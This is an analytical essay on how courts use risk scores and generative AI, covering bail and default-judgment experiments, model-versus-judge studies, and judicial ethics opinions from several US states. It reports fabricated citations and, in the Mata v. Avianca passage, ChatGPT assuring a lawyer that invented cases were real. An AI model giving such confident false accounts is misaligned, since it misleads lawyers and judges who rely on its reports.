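The score alone did worse than the commissioners. Since nobody in Dane County had let the formula decide alone, the researchers could calculate only a range for its errors, but automatically following its recommendations would clearly have led to more unnecessary cash bail, especially for non-white arrestees. The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model that is now well out of date, and told it to act as a Dane County judge. Its decisions were also harsher than the commissioners'. This comparison was not quite fair, because the commissioners had also read the police account and heard from two lawyers.

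Whether the commissioners do better than the score depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. They do better if a needless demand for cash is at least roughly as harmful as a mistaken release. If a mistaken release is many times worse, the data don't show which does better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues present their figures as an illustration of their method. The method assumes that the printout could affect people's behaviour only by changing the bail decision, which looks doubtful here. Greiner and colleagues reported that commissioners rarely set a supervision level for people they referred to pretrial staff. The staff took the level from the printout if there was one and otherwise used their own judgement. Some people may therefore have had more or fewer check-ins because of the printout, even if it didn't change their bail. The effect was probably small, given how similar the two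 groups' outcomes were.

### Judges who overrule a score

Dane County's commissioners decided against the tool's advice in about a quarter of the cases where they had its printout. This is evidence of independence, but it helps defendants and the public only if the commissioners were right to disagree.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in another US city from October 2016 onwards. It found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. A small minority of judges did better than the algorithm. The study compared judges who released different proportions of defendants, which requires more assumptions than a randomised trial of the tool, as in Dane County.

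The Dane County commissioners outperformed their tool, while most of the other city's judges underperformed theirs. Both results could easily be true, because the tools and courts were different and a less accurate tool is easier to beat. How much a judge should defer therefore depends on how accurate the tool is locally, which nobody can work out during a five-minute hearing.

A judge may also depart from a score for reasons that have nothing to do with predicting crime. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied the introduction of risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but they also departed from the recommendations in consistent ways, which suggests that they had other goals. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce incarceration. The judges' departures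 from the recommendations may still have been reasonable. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a shorter sentence because of his age may be ignoring a real risk factor, but many people would say the defendant deserves the leniency anyway.

Findings by Alex Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, are more troubling for the idea that responsibility keeps judges careful. Kentucky's bail judges already had algorithmic predictions when the state began adding recommendations in some cases but not others. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges less to fear from a mistake. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime is still formally responsible, but can point out that the official tool recommended release.

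Cover from blame may have been useful here, if fear of blame had been making judges too harsh. Fear can also make judges follow a tool more closely. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing a partisan re-election contest became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct by defendants awaiting trial changed little. Elections are one of the few ways to hold a state judge to account, but here they changed judges' decisions without improving their use of the algorithm.

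### Working with a language model

The closest experiment to state court work with generative AI concerns debt cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant never responds to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment, and the court is supposed to check the paperwork before granting it. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that court attorneys there have four minutes per case to verify over a dozen requirements. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to companies that buy old debts. The court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases and awarded less in another 10%.

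The team built an assistant on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. For each legal requirement, the assistant assesses whether the filings satisfy it and links to the passage that supports the answer. Before the model writes its explanation, the software discards any quotation it cannot find in the original documents.

The researchers then recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned some of them to use the assistant. Each student had up to ten minutes to review each of 12 cases. The students with the assistant were 6% more accurate and took about 26% less time per requirement. They improved most on questions that required searching through pages of records. For example, accuracy on whether the debt was too old to sue over rose from 78% to 88%.

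The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they showed some automation bias by accepting some wrong answers on requirements that students without the assistant had got right. The gains from following good advice outweighed the harm from this bias. Both groups spotted only half of the cases where the company couldn't prove it owned the debt, though there were only six such cases.

This is good evidence that a person can supervise a language model when the model shows where each answer came from and the person has time to check. Court staff may not have that time. The students had more than twice as long per case as the court's attorneys and worked from an explicit checklist. However, the court's own review was a low standard for the assistant to beat. The court had rejected none of the 92 cases that the researchers sampled from default requests, although six had defects serious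 enough to rule out judgment.

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, which randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant connected to Pakistani case law and statutes, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT with a general course on law and technology instead of that training, and the third got only the general course.

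The training specific to JudgeGPT made judges use it about four times as much. It also led them to ask for more help with improving and summarising text, and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, where invented legal authority is more likely and checking takes longer. Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases, about 6.3% more in a district with a typical share of them. Appeals fell slightly.

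The researchers treat the appeal rate as a measure of quality, but it is a weak one because a smoothly written order with a wrong citation may attract fewer appeals than a clumsy one with correct citations. The experiment shows that judges with AI and suitable training can get through more work, but not how often they signed orders containing false statements.

### Models in place of judges

Posner and Saran (2026) compared a model with judges directly in *Judge AI*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other scholars had run on 31 US federal judges. Each judge had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy for the defendant swayed the judges, although it is legally irrelevant. GPT-4o ignored it and followed precedent, as law students had done in the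 same experiment.

In a follow-up paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran tested GPT-5 with a second experiment that had first been run on judges. In this experiment too, the judges had paid little attention to the law, but they had not favoured the sympathetic party. GPT-5 did not favour that party either, and it followed the law more closely than the judges had.

These results make it harder to assume that a judge who departs from a model's draft is correcting it, because sometimes the judge will be wrong. But the experiments used invented cases with all the relevant facts supplied. They also tested the model and the judges separately, so they can't show what happens when a judge reads the model's answer first. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued in an April 2026 lecture that models were unlikely to replace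 human judges soon.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) claims more than its design supports. It found that language models' sentences fell closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences did, and suggests that well-prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately. But a program that gave every defendant in a test case the judges' average sentence would score perfectly on this measure without considering the case. The result is little evidence of whether the judges' average was right. It is decent evidence that models are consistent, which matters to defendants whose sentences now depend on which judge they get.

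### Why a draft may be harder to resist than a score

General research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machine advice, gives some reason to trust judges with such advice. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that much of the evidence for this bias came from online workers, who had no stake in the task and earned more by rushing. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found a much weaker effect or none.

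The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

The main reason to be careful about applying the Dane County result to AI-drafted orders is that rejecting a draft takes more work than ignoring a risk score. Ignoring a score adds almost no work for a commissioner, who still has the police account and the lawyers' arguments and has to choose a type of bail either way. A judge who rejects a draft order has to write another one, when signing the first would take seconds.

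A draft also contains many choices that a score leaves to the judge, including which facts to select, how to frame the legal question and which arguments to answer. If it omits the losing side's best point, a judge who reads only the draft won't know that anything is missing. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions, reports that experiments have found anchoring in jurors and professional judges, meaning that the first figure they see pulls their own estimate towards it. A draft that opens with the outcome could plausibly have a similar effect, but none of these studies tested that.

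A draft is easier to supervise than a score in one respect, because a clerk can look up the draft's citations and a score has none. The Los Angeles assistant worked as well as it did partly because students could check each answer against a page. Legal reasoning and omissions are harder to check this way.

It is also harder to measure whether judges supervise drafts well. In Dane County the researchers could wait two years and count arrests and missed court dates, but no similar later event shows whether a ruling on a contested motion was right. An experimenter could plant fabricated and misattributed citations in draft orders and count how many the judges caught. Neither the Los Angeles nor the Pakistani experiment did this.

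*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) surveyed 380 law students in India and found that those who had already come across fabricated citations reported verifying AI output more often. This is weak evidence, because the students may have exaggerated and those who check more would also find more fakes. The study also tested leading models on Indian law and found that they could give confident but wrong answers about recent changes to statutes, with an error rate that peaked at 31.7%. If people mostly start checking after a bad experience, some judges will start only after they have signed an order containing an AI error.

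## West Virginia, Michigan and Arizona: applying judicial ethics rules to AI

Ethics bodies have tried to get judges to check AI output before they have a bad experience with it. West Virginia and Michigan published the first two judicial ethics opinions on AI within two weeks of each other in October 2023. The West Virginia opinion covers which tasks a judge may give to AI, while the Michigan opinion is mostly about what a judge must know about AI. Arizona later added a similar duty to the comment to its competence rule. None of these texts settles when using AI to draft a ruling amounts to letting it decide the case, or whether a judge may ask a chatbot about a pending case.

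### West Virginia: AI as a law clerk

West Virginia's Judicial Investigation Commission issued Advisory Opinion 2023-22 in answer to a question about when judges may use AI in their work. The Judicial Conduct Reporter (2024), a newsletter on judicial ethics and discipline, quotes the opinion at length.

Judges may use AI for research. The commission warned that older tools could miss relevant documents and that general-purpose ones could produce inaccurate or offensive material. It thought specialised tools were much better, provided judges used them for their intended purpose.

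The commission called drafting "a gray area". Judges can let Microsoft Word correct their spelling and grammar, but the commission wanted "extreme caution" before they let AI write findings, conclusions or the decision itself. It said a judge should "NEVER use AI to reach a conclusion" (capitals in original) about the outcome of a case.

The commission's general advice was to think of AI as a law clerk. A clerk may research and draft but never decides the case, and a judge who breaks the code of judicial conduct can't blame the clerk or say "AI made me do it". The judge must choose the outcome first and tell the program, so that the draft matches the decision. The judge must then check that the draft contains current case law and is "error free". If the commission meant "error free" literally, no judge could meet that standard every time. The commission also told judges to find out what a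 product does with the information they enter, especially in juvenile and child abuse cases.

The West Virginia Judicial Investigation Commission's official index, *Advisory Opinions*, lists five rules for this opinion. Rule 2.5(A), on competence, supports the duty to keep learning about AI and probably the duty to check its drafts. Rule 2.2 requires judges to be fair and impartial. The commission feared that a program might have built-in biases, or that a drafting tool might develop biases over time from the judge's own way of thinking.

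Rule 2.4(B) forbids judges to let outside interests or relationships influence their judgment. A biased program could be such an influence, though the rule was presumably written with relatives and business partners in mind. Rule 2.7 requires judges to decide their assigned cases, and a judge who let software pick the winner would not have done so. Rule 1.2, on public confidence, applies in both situations, since few litigants would trust a court that decided cases in either way.

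The commission justified its ban on AI deciding outcomes by citing "perceived bias." That is a weak reason for an absolute rule, because it wouldn't apply to a program less biased than the average judge, as GPT-4o seemed to be in Posner and Saran's experiment. The law clerk comparison offers a better reason. Even a fair and clever clerk doesn't decide cases, because the state gave that power to the judge.

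### Michigan: competence that has to be kept up

The State Bar of Michigan's judicial ethics committee issued *JI-155* in 2023. Michigan's code consists of broad canons instead of the ABA's numbered rules, and the committee based the opinion mainly on Canon 3(A)(1), under which a judge should be faithful to the law and "maintain professional competence in it".

That canon covers competence in the law rather than in technology. The committee argued that lawyers already have a duty of technological competence, because a comment to their own competence rule mentions it, and that judges need the same competence as courts come to use more technology. It also relied on a second canon, which requires competence in judicial administration and is a better fit for scheduling and transcription software. Extending the first canon to technology is still reasonable, because a judge who doesn't know that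 a research tool can invent cases can't tell whether its answer is the law.

The duty covers the tools that judges and their staff use daily and those used by the lawyers who appear before them. Even a Michigan judge who never uses AI must therefore know enough about it to question a brief that a lawyer may have prepared with it.

The duty is continuing partly because the canon's verb is "maintain" and partly because the technology changes. The committee warned that courts may have to re-evaluate an AI tool repeatedly, even when precedent about that tool already exists. Its explanation, that most AI programs keep learning as they receive new data, is only roughly right for chatbots. A language model does not usually change with each conversation, but the company replaces it with a new version, often under the same product name. The judge's problem is much the same, because the model tested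 in January may have been replaced by June. Utah's judiciary approved three chatbots by name in October 2023, and Marchant (2024) called the list "seriously outdated" the following summer in *Artificial Intelligence, Judges, and Legal Ethics*.

The committee said much less than West Virginia's commission about what judges may do with AI. It wanted judges to distinguish between using AI "to decide" and using it "to inform a decision". It mentioned sentencing, bail, probation and parole, so it had risk scores in mind as well as newer tools. Wisconsin's Chief Justice Roggensack drew a similar distinction in *Loomis* between relying on a score and considering it, and the committee's version has the same weakness in close cases.

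The committee makes the line even less clear in its conclusion, where it refers to AI tools on which judges' "judgment will be based" and asks only for "reasonable steps" to ensure proper use. That standard is more forgiving and more realistic than "error free".

The committee asked judges to explain on the record how they reached their conclusions. This gives an appeals court some reasoning to review, but judges can comply without mentioning AI.

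Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, called the opinion well crafted and thought its reasoning would presumably apply in other states, whose competence rules are nearly identical. Arizona's courts decided to put the duty in writing.

### Arizona: technology in the comment

In October 2024, Arizona's steering committee on AI and the courts asked the state Supreme Court to add technology to the definition of competence in the comment to Rule 2.5, which used the ABA's wording. David Byers, the courts' administrative director, made the request on the committee's behalf, and Mathes (2024) posted it as *R-24-0052 Petition to Amend Rule 2.5, Comment 1*. The public had until 1 May 2025 to comment.

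The court agreed. From 1 January 2026, competence includes knowing the benefits and risks of "technology relevant to service as a judicial officer", according to *AI Drives Arizona's First-in-Nation Judicial Tech Competence Rule*, an article by the court-reporting company Esquire Solutions. The title's "First-in-Nation" claim is questionable because Indiana's comment to the same rule also covers technology.

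The new wording doesn't mention AI, so it should not go out of date as quickly as a list of products would. It also doesn't cover research, drafting or outcomes, so an Arizona judge can't use it to determine whether a chatbot may write the first draft of a custody order.

The new comment's main effect may be to stop judges from using ignorance of AI's risks as an excuse. Suppose a judge signs an order containing a fabricated citation and says nobody told her that chatbots invent them. A disciplinary commission could have faulted her under the old comment for not being thorough, and under the new one it can add that her job required her to know the risk.

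### How much force each text has

An advisory opinion is an expert prediction of how judicial ethics rules apply. It doesn't bind a court, and a judge who ignores it has broken the code only if the opinion's interpretation of the code was correct. The State Bar of Michigan's committee does not discipline judges, so it has to persuade them to follow its opinion.

The West Virginia Judicial Investigation Commission is in a stronger position because it also determines whether there is probable cause to charge a judge with violating the code. It has already told judges, in capital letters, not to let AI choose the outcome of a case.

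Arizona's rule is binding, but the new words are in a comment, and comments in codes based on the ABA's model explain the rules without adding obligations. Under the Arizona Supreme Court's *Ariz. R. Commi. Judi. Cond. Preamble* (2001), the court adopts the code, a separate commission runs the disciplinary system, and the court reviews any recommendation to censure, suspend or remove a judge. The commission would have to charge a judge with incompetence under Rule 2.5 and use the comment to show what competence means. That should not be difficult, because the court that wrote the comment also makes the final decision on what the rule means.

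It might be harder in Pennsylvania. The state's supreme court did not mention the comments when it adopted its judicial code, and the Pennsylvania Judicial Ethics Advisory Board acknowledges in a footnote in *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that their effect is "unclear". The board still uses them to interpret the rules.

In Pennsylvania, disciplinary authorities may take into account that a judge complied with the board's general guidance, such as this document on AI. If the judge requested an advisory opinion and followed it, the authorities must give that "substantial weight". A judge planning an unusual use of AI would therefore do better to request an opinion than to rely on the guidance.

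A judicial conduct commission can bring a case even if the ethics rules have no comment on technology. Above the Law, a legal news site, reported that a New York judge resigned while facing charges that included failing to monitor his official email account for more than three years. But failing to check email is much easier to prove than a poor understanding of language models.

### Where Pennsylvania differs

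The Pennsylvania board published its guidance in December 2025, two days after the state supreme court's interim policy on generative AI took effect. In spring 2025, Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the "AI Judge"*, had found only the West Virginia and Michigan opinions. The Pennsylvania board could draw on two more years of experience than was available when those opinions were written.

It requires more of judges than Michigan does. Every judge must have a basic understanding of AI, and one who intends to use generative AI must be proficient in its capabilities and limits. The board first calls proficiency an ethical obligation for judges generally, but later wants them to be competent "and, preferably, proficient". The sensible reading is that the higher standard applies to judges who use generative AI.

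Judges have no duty to use AI, but the board suggests in a footnote that the comments on avoiding delay and unnecessary cost "may promote" its use. West Virginia's commission treated AI mainly as a risk to manage, but on the board's view, a judge with a two-year backlog might have an ethical reason to try it, though the board stops well short of calling it misconduct to refuse.

The board also treats following the supreme court's AI policy as part of the duty of competence. A judge who breaches this administrative policy, for example by using a forbidden tool, could therefore commit an ethics violation even if the resulting order had no errors.

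The board is more permissive about drafting than West Virginia. It accepts that generative AI may help with preliminary research or drafting and doesn't repeat the warning about extreme caution, though it insists that judges verify everything. But it is stricter about the judge's own work, saying that AI cannot replace a judge's discernment in decisions or in "credibility determinations", meaning judgments about which witnesses to believe.

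### Is drafting a way of deciding?

West Virginia addresses the delegation problem by having the judge decide before the program writes the ruling. This rules out the worst case, in which a judge uploads two briefs, asks for a ruling and signs whatever comes back. The approach works less well when the ruling depends on many smaller decisions.

Suppose the judge in a custody dispute decides after the hearing that the father should have the children. She tells an AI program her decision, and it writes the findings that the law requires on a list of factors. One finding is that the mother was evasive about her work schedule. The judge had not thought so, but she leaves it in because it fits the result. She has done what West Virginia asked, because she chose the outcome. But the finding about the mother came from the software, and an appeals court will normally defer to it on the assumption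 that the judge watched the mother testify and formed a view. Pennsylvania's guidance deals with this case better because it specifically mentions credibility.

Courts have already dealt with judges who decide a case and then have another person write up the decision. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985), a federal trial judge announced his decision with brief reasons and then asked the winning side's lawyer to write detailed findings. The US Supreme Court criticised judges who adopt such drafts word for word, but it treated the findings as the judge's own. By that standard, a judge who uses AI to write up a decision already made does not delegate the decision. The losing side in *Anderson*, however, saw the proposed findings and could object before the judge adopted them, whereas normally nobody outside chambers sees an AI draft.

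Deciding first also has a drawback. Judges sometimes change their minds while writing, because an argument that sounded right at the hearing doesn't work on paper. A program told to write a ruling for the landlord will generally produce one, however weak the landlord's case. If the real authorities don't support the result, the draft is probably more likely to contain fabricated or misattributed ones. A working group of the New York City Bar Association, quoted by Browning, worried instead that AI drafts might influence rulings "in unintended ways".

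Richard Re, a law professor whom Browning also quotes, proposes that judges use AI to challenge their own reasoning. The program could suggest counterarguments or point out problems in the judge's prose, much as a good clerk does. This seems better than having it write up a conclusion the judge has already reached, and the judge still has to answer the objections. But this use is hard to classify under West Virginia's scheme, because if an objection from the AI changes the judge's mind, the AI has helped determine the outcome.

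Other states set different limits. New Jersey's supreme court lets judges use AI only for select purposes, such as preliminary gathering and organisation. Utah's interim rules allow AI to prepare draft documents if a judicial officer reviews them to make sure the law "is applied properly" to the facts. Browning points out that this seems to let the AI apply the law, and asks whether that differs from deciding the case. It doesn't in a dispute over whether a tenant gave proper notice, because applying the notice statute to the tenant's letter settles the dispute.

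Marchant and Browning both read Utah's rules as allowing AI drafts but not AI-written final versions, and Marchant thinks judges in general should follow that distinction. But an AI draft becomes the final version if the judge signs it unchanged. Unless the rule requires the judge to rewrite the draft, the ban amounts to a duty to review it.

A better test of delegation is whether the judge could explain the ruling, including its findings, without looking at the draft. This would permit heavy use of AI in a routine scheduling order and very little in a contested custody case. However, an ethics body could not easily check whether a judge meets this test. West Virginia Explorer's *West Virginia University study finds judges welcome AI* reports that judges interviewed for a 2026 study were committed to keeping decisions in human hands, but judges would be unlikely to tell a researcher otherwise.

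### Asking a chatbot about a case

A judge who types questions into a chatbot seems most likely to break Rule 2.9, which covers outside communications and independent fact-finding. But West Virginia's index doesn't list the rule, the Michigan committee did not discuss that state's equivalent, and the Pennsylvania board doesn't mention the rule. *AI & the courts*, a short May 2024 guide from the National Center for State Courts, does warn that relying on information from AI may breach the ban on independent investigation.

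Whether an AI tool's answer counts as a communication to the judge depends on what the judge asks. Asking about the law, such as how long a creditor has to sue on a written contract, is legal research. Judges have always looked up law that neither side cited, and a treatise or database doesn't count as a communication from its publisher. West Virginia's permission for judges to use AI for research makes sense only if AI answers about the law are treated the same way.

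The rule's notice procedure for outside legal experts is poorly suited to chatbots because it protects litigants against a particular person's private views or interests, and a chatbot ordinarily has no stake in the case. The company that makes the chatbot might have one, so a judge hearing a suit against OpenAI should not ask ChatGPT which side should win.

A question about the facts is much more dangerous. If a judge uses either a chatbot or a search engine to find out whether a certain ladder is known to collapse, and no witness has testified about it, she is investigating independently. Even a correct answer is a problem, because the manufacturer never had the chance to dispute it. The same problem can arise by accident if a judge asks only for a summary of the filings and the model includes a detail from its training data. A tool that links each statement to a page of the record makes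 this easier to catch.

The most useful questions for a judge to ask AI fall between law and fact. Goddard, the federal magistrate judge, told the ABA Journal that in technical cases she asks AI what questions a judge should put to the litigants, based on their briefs. "Some of it is junk, right?" she said, but it helps her think. A state judge who did this would probably comply with Rule 2.9, since she would ask the questions in open court, where the parties could answer them. Asking the same tool which brief is stronger is riskier, because the parties will never see the reply.

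West Virginia's commission compared AI to a law clerk to explain why judges must check its work. The comparison is much more convincing for that purpose than as a reason to let judges discuss cases with a chatbot. Rule 2.9 lets judges consult their staff, though even a clerk may not bring in outside facts. A clerk also works under the judge's control, keeps the court's confidences and can step aside from a case involving a relative, while a commercial chatbot does none of this.

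A 2024 case before Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta is a harder example. It depended on whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy included installing an in-ground trampoline. Newsom found the dictionaries unhelpful, so he had his clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning, and then asked it whether installing the trampoline counted. Courts treat the meaning of a contract as a legal question and consult dictionaries freely. But how ordinary people use a word is also a factual question, and Newsom's second question came close to asking ChatGPT how to decide the case.

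Newsom published the exchange in a separate opinion agreeing with the result, so the parties could read it only when it was too late to respond before the ruling. A state judge who wanted to try this could send the parties the questions and answers before ruling and invite comments. This would be fair to both sides and would satisfy the expert procedure if it applied.

If a judge has not told the parties about using AI, a record of the prompts may be the only way to find out later whether a fact came from the case file or the model. The Pennsylvania board recommends that chambers track their use of generative AI, partly because the state's policy allows for a disclosure requirement in the future. A log listing only the date and the tool's name would satisfy a disclosure rule but would not be enough to resolve a complaint under Rule 2.9.

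## Illinois: the judge is responsible and filers need not disclose AI

Since 1 January 2025, an Illinois Supreme Court policy has authorised judges and their staff to use AI, on the principle that "Judges remain ultimately responsible for their decisions, irrespective of technological advancements." Illinois does not require judges to log or disclose their AI use, and the court added no list of approved tools, compulsory training or new ethics rule. This makes Illinois a good place to study the effect of that principle by itself.

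### What the court authorised

The Illinois Judicial Conference, the planning body for the state's courts, set up the task force that produced the policy in January 2024. Only six of its 21 members were judges. According to Bloomberg Law's *Illinois Task Force Explores How AI Could Speed Up Litigation* (2024), members hoped AI would help judges analyse briefs, research the law and produce opinions faster. Judge Jeffrey Goffinet, one of the co-chairs, thought the worst outcome would be for the courts to do nothing with AI. When the Illinois Supreme Court (2024) announced the policy that December, Chief Justice Mary Jane Theis said that "our current rules are sufficient to govern its use", but that the court would regularly reassess them.

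2Civility's *Illinois Supreme Court Releases Policy on AI in State Courts*, on the website of the court's professionalism commission, reproduces the short policy in full. Under the policy, AI use by litigants, lawyers, judges, clerks, research attorneys and similar staff "may be expected, should not be discouraged, and is authorized", as long as it complies with legal and ethical standards. Before using an AI tool, users must understand both AI's general capabilities and that particular tool. They must also review the output thoroughly and protect confidential information.

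Some of the policy's wording fits lawyers better than judges. Users must review AI content before "submitting it in any court proceeding", but judges issue orders rather than submit them. The court presumably meant to cover rulings too, since the sentence applies to "all users". The policy makes lawyers, judges and people without lawyers accountable for their final work, but it leaves out the clerks and research attorneys whose AI use it authorises, probably because judges already answer for their staff's work.

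### Disclosure in filings and in rulings

The policy has one sentence on disclosure: "Disclosure of AI use should not be required in a pleading." Strictly speaking, a pleading sets out a party's claims or defences, such as a complaint or an answer. Most case citations appear in motions and briefs, which are not pleadings in this sense, but the court probably meant filings in general. *Illinois Supreme Court Provides Guidance on AI Use in Legal Proceedings*, by the law firm Taft, interprets the sentence as a recommendation that judges not make lawyers disclose AI use in drafting pleadings.

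Some trial judges have not followed that recommendation. Five months after the policy took effect, Judge Luis Berrones of Lake County ordered anyone who used AI to draft a filing to print "AI USED TO DRAFT THIS DOCUMENT" on its first page. His *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courtroom C-204* (Berrones, 2025) exempted spell checkers and grammar checkers. Another courtroom in the same circuit has no general disclosure rule, but its *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (Nineteenth Judicial Circuit Court, 2025) makes filers responsible for accuracy and forbids them to submit unverified citations. In Cook County, which includes Chicago, one courtroom already required disclosure before the policy existed. Its *Standing Order* (Circuit Court of Cook County, 2024) also required parties to state that they had verified every authority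 they cited.

All these orders bind the people who file documents. A ruling is not a pleading, so the policy neither requires judges to disclose their own use of AI nor excuses them from doing so. If a litigant asked an Illinois judge whether AI had written an order, the policy would not require the judge to answer.

The task force's reason for rejecting disclosure could apply to rulings too. Theis, Goffinet and Jakeway (2025), in *AI Task Force’s great work has Illinois Courts on leading edge*, argued that AI is so common that people cannot always separate it from other software, since spell checkers and legal research products rely on it. That is a good objection to a rule covering all AI, but a weaker one to a rule covering only generative AI, which the court distinguished from spell check in its guide for judges. Labelling is sometimes easy. In a newsletter article on AI in the courts,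 Michael Chmiel, a chief judge who served on the task force, marked which passage came from ChatGPT. It is harder when a research product suggests a paragraph and a clerk rewrites half of it.

A better reason not to require disclosure in filings is that other people check them. In summer 2025, lawyers for the Chicago Housing Authority cited a nonexistent Illinois Supreme Court decision while trying to overturn a multimillion-dollar verdict. The trial judge held a special hearing, and the plaintiff's lawyers moved for sanctions. Shoaff and Libbra point out in *Fake Law, Real Trouble* that the sanctions motion itself contained a fabricated quotation from ChatGPT. An AI label on either document would not have shown which citation was false. Somebody had to look it up, and an opponent has a strong motive to do so before the judge rules. People outside chambers normally can't check a ruling until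 the judge has issued it.

### The reference sheet and the code

The Illinois Supreme Court also gave judges a short guide, the *Judicial Reference Sheet* (2025). It warns of sanctions for lawyers and people representing themselves, and quotes Rule 137, under which signing a filing certifies that the signer has read it and believes, after reasonable inquiry, that it is grounded in fact and law. The sheet repeats that judges are ultimately responsible and quotes two rules from the code of judicial conduct, but it doesn't mention any penalty for judges.

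The two rules are Rule 2.7, on deciding assigned cases, and Rule 1.2, on public confidence. The sheet doesn't quote Rule 2.9 in the Illinois Judicial Inquiry Board's *Code of Judicial Conduct*, which would have fitted better than Rule 2.7 because it expressly requires judges who consult staff to decide the matter personally.

Most of the sheet's practical advice is sensible. Judges should assume that filings were written with AI, check citations, and keep confidential material out of public tools such as ChatGPT. They should also watch for real cases that do not contain the language a lawyer attributes to them. The advice on judges' own drafts is less thorough. Judges must review AI output for accuracy and bias, but the sheet also states that such output "comes from sourced material". This could mislead a judge who doesn't know that AI can invent citations, which the sheet explains only as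 a problem in lawyers' filings. The sheet does not call for disclosure of AI use, and only reminds judges to credit sources to prevent copyright infringement.

Illinois left out the part of the ABA's Rule 2.9 that lets judges consult outside legal experts with notice to the parties, which might have given judges a proper way to consult chatbots. If an Illinois judge's exchange with a chatbot is neither legal research nor similar to consulting staff, the judge can't make it proper by following the expert procedure. The AI policy's general permission to use AI is weak support for arguing that a judge may seek outside views on a pending case.

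The code may already require disclosure in one situation. A judge who inadvertently receives an improper communication about the substance of a case must promptly tell the parties what it was and let them respond. Suppose a judge asks an AI tool to summarise a personal injury file, and the summary mentions a product recall that isn't in the record. If that counts as a communication, the judge has to tell both sides about it. This duty wouldn't cover ordinary drafting or research, and it depends on the judge noticing that the recall isn't in the file.

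As for discipline, a comment to the rule on impartiality excuses good-faith errors of fact or law. The competence rule has no such comment, so a careless judge could still violate it. Discipline depends on factors such as how serious the conduct was and whether it formed a pattern. As in Maine, a judge who honestly missed one fabricated citation would therefore probably not be disciplined. Being "ultimately responsible" would then mean little more than that an appeals court might undo the ruling and that the judge could not blame the software.

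### The argument for adding no new rules

The task force considered changing the code and asked how a first draft by generative AI differs from one by a law clerk. Theis and colleagues do not record a direct answer, but they report that the task force concluded the code "applies fully" to AI.

That conclusion seems to follow from how judges already work with law clerks. A judge can sign a ruling written by a clerk one year out of law school, and few lawyers would call this improper if the judge read the draft, agreed with it and made the decision. The parties don't learn which paragraphs the clerk wrote, and an appeals court doesn't ask. The judge's duties come from deciding the case and signing the order. Signing a draft without reading it therefore breaches those duties in the same way whether a clerk, a lawyer or a program wrote it.

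A rule about responsibility also has the practical advantage of covering products that were unknown when the court adopted it. A list of approved chatbots can be out of date within months, as Utah's was. Goffinet told the Illinois Bar Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2025) that keeping up with the technology was "like trying to catch campfire smoke in your hands on a windy day". He accepted that people could misuse AI, but said the same of email and digital photographs, and he trusted the justice system to contain abuses. The task force also worried that special rules would discourage people from using helpful tools.

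This seems right as a rule about blame. A judge who could blame the software would have less reason to check it, and the losing party would have nobody to hold accountable. The principle is less useful for preventing errors, because it sets no standard for how much checking is enough. Kentucky's bail judges were also formally responsible for their decisions, and official recommendations still swayed them.

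### How far AI resembles a law clerk

A judge can ask a clerk how she found a case, whether she read all of it and what she left out, and the clerk can learn from her mistakes. A chatbot will also answer such questions, but its answers may be no more reliable than its draft. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 federal case that made fabricated citations famous, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had given him were real, and it answered that they were. *Paste in Haste* (Andreoni, 2026) retells the story on the Illinois courts' website. Andreoni works for the agency that disciplines the state's lawyers.

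Defenders of the comparison can reply that a judge doesn't need to question the software if it links each statement to a source. The Los Angeles experiment on default judgments supports them, since students caught most of the assistant's mistakes when they could check its answers against the filings. But links only help with what is in the draft, while a good clerk will also mention, unprompted, that the losing side has a better argument than its lawyer made. A court can't correct a commercial model the way a judge corrects a clerk, but it can train the judge. Illinois promises to support education on AI but doesn't require it.

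AI errors can also be harder to spot than a clerk's. Andreoni points out that AI rarely expresses uncertainty. A clerk who is struggling with an issue usually shows it through a vague paragraph or a note saying she couldn't find much, but an AI draft can be as fluent where it is wrong as where it is right. One could reply that judges should check AI drafts more carefully, and that the policy already requires a thorough review.

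That reply is correct, but it undermines the clerk comparison, which explains well who is responsible but is a poor guide to how much to verify. Andreoni advises treating AI output like a first draft from a junior lawyer or law clerk and personally verifying every fact, quotation and citation, even if the first few are accurate. Few judges would do this for a clerk they have worked with for three years. They trust her because her earlier memos were sound and because she tells them when she is unsure. A judge who gave an AI tool the same trust after a few months of good results would probably check too little.

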